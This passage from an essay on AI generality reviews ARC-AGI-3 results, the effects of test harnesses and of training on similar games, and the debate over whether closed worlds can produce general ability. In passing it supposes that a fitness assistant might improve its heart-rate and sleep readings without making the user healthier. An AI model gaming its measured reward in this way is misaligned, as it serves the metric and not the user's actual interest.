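| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

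The early gap between people and AI on this test has closed. Even without the Provider Adapter, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months. The December figures are from the results the foundation released on December 4, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline is the median person who finished each level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. Models that understood a game's rules generally played it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

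Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It described each game in a shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. One plan was to extend one coloured mechanism, then retract another, then shorten the first. GPT-5.5 had often failed to turn its observations into a plan like this.

Astra cost much more per game than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

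The foundation also runs a competition in which smaller systems play other hidden games without internet access. A team from Tufa Labs won a preview in summer 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. Competitors build their systems specifically for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of general adaptability than those of the commercial models.

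In the spring, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

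### What each harness preserves

Under the Standard harness, a model replies to each screen with an action and any notes for later turns. The next turn includes those notes but not the private reasoning that produced them. According to OpenAI's account of the July tests, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost access to its earlier moves.

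The Provider Adapter carries the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its own products.

When OpenAI tested these settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3% with both settings on, and it produced about one sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the Opus 5 score comes from the harder hidden games, where GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%.

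ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same simple interface, and that a truly general system should be able to keep adequate notes for itself. OpenAI replies that a test that discards a model's reasoning after every move measures the harness as well as the model. Chollet partly agreed. In a response quoted by The Decoder, he said general settings available to all of a company's customers are fair to use, but software designed for the benchmark is not. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

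The Provider Adapter score is better for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier. The Standard score is more useful for measuring how well a model can work from its own notes. But even when every model uses the same harness, the harness affects their scores differently, because models trained to rely on retained reasoning lose more performance without it.

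Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. With the Standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so how the adapter handles long conversations probably matters a good deal too.

When people build a harness by hand for these games, they may do some of the system's adapting for it. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

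The foundation presents this as evidence that such harnesses work on games their designers have seen and fail on unfamiliar ones. But TR87 is not one of the three games it says the researchers worked from, and they could not see the full public set at the time, so by that account both games were new to the harness. The result is better evidence that a strategy built for a few games can work very well on one new game and not at all on another. An average over a few games is therefore unreliable.

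### Practice on similar games

A private test can still be familiar to a model if it resembles what the model has practised. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 kept their test puzzles private, but they resembled the public ones. A company could ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of these puzzles, the model would probably have already solved one close to any given test puzzle.

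The foundation believes that training of this kind, deliberate or not, affected results on both tests. Its main published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles are stored as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. The prompt did not mention ARC or the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material in training. It doesn't show how much that raised the score, or that Google included the material on purpose, since the public puzzles are available online.

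ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for, because most of its games are hidden and differ from the public ones. But companies can tell from the public games what kind of game to build. By May, people and programs had played ARC-AGI-3 games more than a million times, and the foundation had published its analysis of how models failed. Companies were also buying large numbers of new training environments for other purposes, and models could learn the same habits of exploration from some of these. Testing commercial models also requires sending the semi-private games through the companies' own systems, and the foundation accepts that this carries a small risk of leaks.

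It is unclear how much similar material the later models trained on. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credits Claude Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and memorised solutions alone would hardly explain Astra's detailed notes on each game. But a model could also learn to reason well about games whose rules aren't explained by practising on thousands of them. It would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game, but it would already have learned how such games tend to work and which experiments are worth trying.

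By Chollet's definition, the result would mean something different if Astra had practised on many close imitations of the games. Its low action counts would partly reflect that practice, and would understate how much practice its skill required. The human testers had never seen an ARC-AGI-3 game before, although many had presumably played other video games.

Researchers could settle this by training two copies of a model, one with game-like environments and one without, and testing both on the hidden games. Without that comparison, the first results on a new kind of test are easier to interpret than later ones, because companies have had less time to train on imitations of it. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

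## Can a closed world produce general ability?

Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover each game's rules and goal, but the designers fixed both before anyone played. Each game is therefore a closed world, in which somebody has already decided what can exist, what can happen and what counts as winning. An old sceptical argument holds that success in such worlds doesn't lead to general ability:

1. A system learns only what its world demands.
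2. A closed world fixes in advance what is relevant and what counts as success.
3. General ability includes working out what is relevant and what counts as success.
4. Mastering closed worlds therefore does not produce general ability.

### Blocks, bananas and soda cans

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, was an early target of the argument. It obeyed commands and answered questions about a "micro-world" of blocks and pyramids on a screen. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1998), a long-standing critic of AI, recalled in a lecture at the University of Houston that researchers then hoped to duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds. They already considered games too narrow for some purposes, and an *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* from the period calls the blocks world and children's stories better than puzzles and games for studying common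 sense.

Critics such as Dreyfus doubted that larger worlds would be enough. Someone clearing a table for a friend has to notice that one cup still has coffee in it and that the birthday cake should stay. SHRDLU never had to make such judgements, because Winograd had already chosen the few features of a block that mattered. Even with more blocks, the programmer would still have made that choice.

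*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) similarly argues that whoever describes a problem for a program has already done part of the thinking. Its example is a classic puzzle about a monkey that needs a box to reach some bananas. Programmers represented the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what was above what, which is enough to solve the puzzle but useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks summed up traditional AI as "sophisticated reasoning in rather impoverished domains", done in the hope that the ideas would work in richer ones.

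Brooks built robots instead. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices taking empty soda cans from desks. Its arm began to move when its wheels stopped, and its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers. A person could therefore hand it a can, although its program had no specific instructions for this.

Brooks objected to programs that relied on descriptions written by people, so his criticism applies less to a network that learns from the screen and has to find its own description. The network's designers still choose its actions and reward, but Herbert's builders also chose its task, which was collecting soda cans. Being physical is neither necessary nor sufficient for a world to be open. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes operating systems and databases as real environments for software agents. People use these for their own purposes, and nobody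 designed them as tests of intelligence.

### Chess as a fruit fly

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended chess as a subject for experiments. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), he credits Alexander Kronrod with calling chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. He imagines someone in 1910 urging the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to study elephants because they are more useful than flies. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies breed in two weeks and thousands of them fit in a bottle.

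This defence is compatible with the sceptics' conclusion. Geneticists learned about inheritance in general from experiments on flies, and AI researchers can likewise learn general methods from chess, such as AlphaZero's, even if their program learns only chess. McCarthy also accepted that chess "requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others", in a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes.

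McCarthy thought computer chess had mostly wasted its opportunity. His *AI as Sport* (1997) compares the field to what genetics would have been if geneticists had concentrated on breeding flies for racing. Human players examine only promising moves and split a position into parts they can analyse separately. Chess programs had largely replaced both methods with computing power. McCarthy argued that on a board of 8 × 32 squares, people would play almost as well as usual, but the programs of the time would be unable to search deeply.

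Even an expert can find it hard to predict which methods a closed world will require. McCarthy expected Go to force programmers to use both selective search and splitting the board into parts. Selective search did return, as AlphaZero's network directs its search towards promising moves. But nobody programmed AlphaZero to split the board, which McCarthy had called absolutely necessary for Go, though its network may have learned to do something similar.

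### Reward in a rich world

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. In its example, a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to find them again and social skill to stop other squirrels from stealing them. The paper conjectures that an agent that learns well by trial and error would develop general intelligence in a rich enough environment.

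They therefore agree with the sceptics that a world's demands shape what a system learns. In Go, which they call a simple environment, the single aim of winning produced skill in openings, tactics and endgames. They expect richer worlds to produce more abilities, perhaps all of them. But nobody decided in advance which features of a squirrel's wood would matter. Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't show that a closed world can be rich enough to produce general ability.

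A reply in TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless and objects that it lacks specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward doesn't explain knowledge, language or generalisation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reject the idea that a single number is sufficient. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that one number can combine several objectives by weighting them, but somebody then has to choose the weights, and so decide in advance what counts as success.

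Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, began a systematic study of whether rewards can express every goal. A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose a robot passes two junctions on every trip, and its owner only wants it to turn the same way at both. If each turn earns a separate reward, then

$$[r_1(L) + r_2(L)] + [r_1(R) + r_2(R)] = [r_1(L) + r_2(R)] + [r_1(R) + r_2(L)]$$

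The two good trips together earn exactly as much as the two bad ones, so the good trips can't both earn more than either bad trip. The designer can fix this by including the first turn in the state at the second junction, but only after realising that the first turn is relevant.

Silver and Sutton, who helped write *Reward is enough*, later looked beyond closed worlds in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The paper calls for agents that learn mainly from their own experience in the world, with rewards based on the effects of their actions. A fitness assistant's reward, for example, might depend on the user's heart rate and sleep. The agent would encounter things that no designer had planned. But somebody would still have to choose what to measure, and the agent might improve the readings without making the user healthier.

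### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions when its world changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model describes what affects what, and how strongly. It can be used to predict the effect of an intervention, whereas a record of which things occur together often can't.

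The theorem covers changes that alter parts of the world without depending on the other parts, such as fixing a room's temperature or moving every object two squares to the left. It also covers random mixtures of such changes. If the agent makes the best decision after every one of them, a researcher who knows how decisions are scored can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the score. If the agent's expected score is slightly below the best possible, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

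The proof requires that the best decision depend on how the world works, and that the agent's decision not affect the things that determine its score. A weather forecaster meets the second condition. A chess player doesn't, but Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such agents. They also exclude rare worlds in which effects cancel out exactly. The proof assumes that the agent is told what has changed, but the theorem also applies to an agent that copes without being told, because that task is harder.

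The proof works by finding the point where the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for guessing correctly whether a lawn is wet. When someone turns on the sprinkler, the lawn is wet with an unknown probability $p$, which is above one half. Now suppose that someone turns on the sprinkler with probability $q$ and otherwise makes sure that the lawn is dry. The lawn is then wet with probability $qp$, so the best guess changes from "dry" to "wet" when

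$$qp = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad p = \frac{1}{2q}$$

If the agent changes its guess at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ is 0.8. The researcher can find the probability with the sprinkler forced off in a similar way. If the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler affects the lawn, and the researcher has learned this from the agent's guesses alone.

### What a versatile agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals instead of the world. It assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences.

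Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $n$ is more than 1, a researcher can use the agent's policy to calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of any transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens 70% of the time, and then return to where it started. It has to make ten attempts and can aim for either "at most $r$ successes" or "more than $r$ successes". The better choice changes from "more than" to "at most" when $r$ reaches 7. The value of $r$ at which a capable robot switches therefore reveals roughly how often the door opens, and more attempts make the estimate more precise.

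For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 201$, the estimate for an event that happens half the time is within 0.053 of the truth. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. The theorem therefore allows even a very capable agent to ignore rare events.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had low average errors. The errors shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, act partly at random or can achieve fewer goals.

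*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many different things. In this theorem, the term means that the policy contains enough information to predict the results of actions. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses this information to plan.

### Why training on one game guarantees neither

Both theorems assume that an agent is already robust or versatile, and neither shows that a particular kind of training will produce such an agent. An agent trained to win one game has pursued one goal under one set of rules, so there is no reason to assume that it is robust or versatile.

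An agent's policy for a single goal can reveal very little about its world. Suppose a robot learns only to reach the right-hand end of a corridor. The best policy is to keep moving right whether each step succeeds 90% of the time or 60%, so the policy doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can similarly be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

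Chess also breaks one of the assumptions in the 2025 theorem, because many positions can't be reached again once a piece is captured. Counting the start of a new game as a move would avoid this. A network trained on one game may still develop a world model, as Othello-GPT's editable board suggests, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

### The light and the door

An agent can play perfectly in one world without learning a basic fact about it. Suppose an agent stands at a junction where it can see a light but not a door around the corner. It earns a point for choosing the door when the door is open, or a longer route when the door is shut. The light is on and the door is open in 30% of rounds, and the light is off and the door is shut in the rest.

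The light and the door could be linked in two ways. In one world the light controls the door, as a signal controls an automatic gate, and in the other the door controls the light, as in a refrigerator. The best policy in both is to choose the door when the light is on. Both worlds also produce the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities, so no learning method could distinguish them using this training alone.

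Now suppose someone forces the light on, and the agent knows this. If the light controls the door, the door will open, but if the door controls the light, the door will still be open only 30% of the time.

| Situation and choice | Success if the light controls the door | Success if the door controls the light |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round, follow the light | 100% | 100% |
| Light forced on, choose the door | 100% | 30% |
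| Light forced on, take the longer route | 0% | 70% |

The agent needs a different policy in each world, but nothing in its training favours the right one. It could predict every ordinary round as well as possible and still not know whether the light controls the door. Richens and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same problem and conclude that adapting to changes in the world requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

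A network may learn more than it needs, so the claim that a system learns *only* what its world demands is too strong. Although the proof of the 2025 theorem uses only $n$ carefully chosen goals, an agent that is competent at those has enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same world. The weaker claim that still holds is that an agent can't learn from its training alone to distinguish between worlds that would have given it the same training. If it guesses correctly, the answer comes from its design or from something it learned elsewhere.

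### Many closed worlds

Training in both worlds can teach the agent to find out which one it is in. Suppose the light is always forced on, and the agent can pay 0.1 points to flick it off and on and listen for the door to move. If half the rounds take place in each world, an agent that always chooses the door averages 0.65 points. One that runs the test first averages

$$\frac{1 + 0.7}{2} - 0.1 = 0.75$$

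In either world alone, the test would lower the score by 0.1 with no benefit, so reward favours it only when the agent doesn't know which world it is in.

A collection of closed worlds is still closed in one sense, because choosing a world at random and hiding the choice from the agent is mathematically the same as putting the agent in one larger world with a hidden state. But the agent now has to work out something the designers already knew, and sceptics overlook this difference. A designer can fix what is relevant and what counts as success without telling the agent either, as in ARC-AGI-3, where recent models have learned to play unfamiliar games very well. Closed worlds can therefore require some of the abilities that sceptics say they leave out.

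Closed worlds can produce general ability, but only within a limited range. An agent could practise on thousands of lights and doors and become very good at testing switches, but if none of its worlds contained a caretaker, it would have no reason to learn to ask one for help. Similarly, the XLand agents adapted to new games, but those games were built from familiar parts.

Working out what counts as success is harder to include in a closed world. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a definite winning condition, but in the invoice dispute the manager or the supplier may change their mind about what they want after seeing the first proposal. Designers can simulate such people, but must then decide how the simulated people will judge the result. Silver and colleagues allow a reward to come from a real person, including for goals the person can recognise but not define. A system trained this way is no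 longer learning in a fully closed world, because the person can object to something nobody had thought of.

### Text from an open world

Language models complicate the argument further because they are trained on an enormous amount of text before they enter any game. With no evidence from the game, a model trained on text about refrigerators might predict that the door controls the light, or, if the scene looked more like a railway crossing, that the light controls the door.

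Pretraining text is also fixed before training begins, so it could be called closed too. Unlike SHRDLU's blocks, though, it was written by people for countless purposes, and nobody selected its contents to define one task. It also describes what happened when people intervened in the world, such as which repair fixed an engine, so it can contain causal information that an agent could never get by passively watching lights and doors. Richens and Everitt note that language models had achieved top accuracy on tests of causal reasoning, though researchers disagreed about whether the models were really reasoning about causes.

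The sceptical argument is therefore much weaker for a language model trained on games than for AlphaZero. Even if every game is closed, the model has other evidence about what people consider relevant or successful. That evidence can mislead it, as when models mistook unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games for Breakout, but further training can teach it to check such assumptions.

For the same reason, a language model's success after game training is poor evidence that closed worlds produce general ability by themselves. A stronger test would be to train an agent from random weights on a huge variety of generated worlds, with no human text, and then give it work that none of those worlds resembled. If it could learn to settle the invoice dispute from a reasonable amount of experience, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent would also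 have to learn to read.
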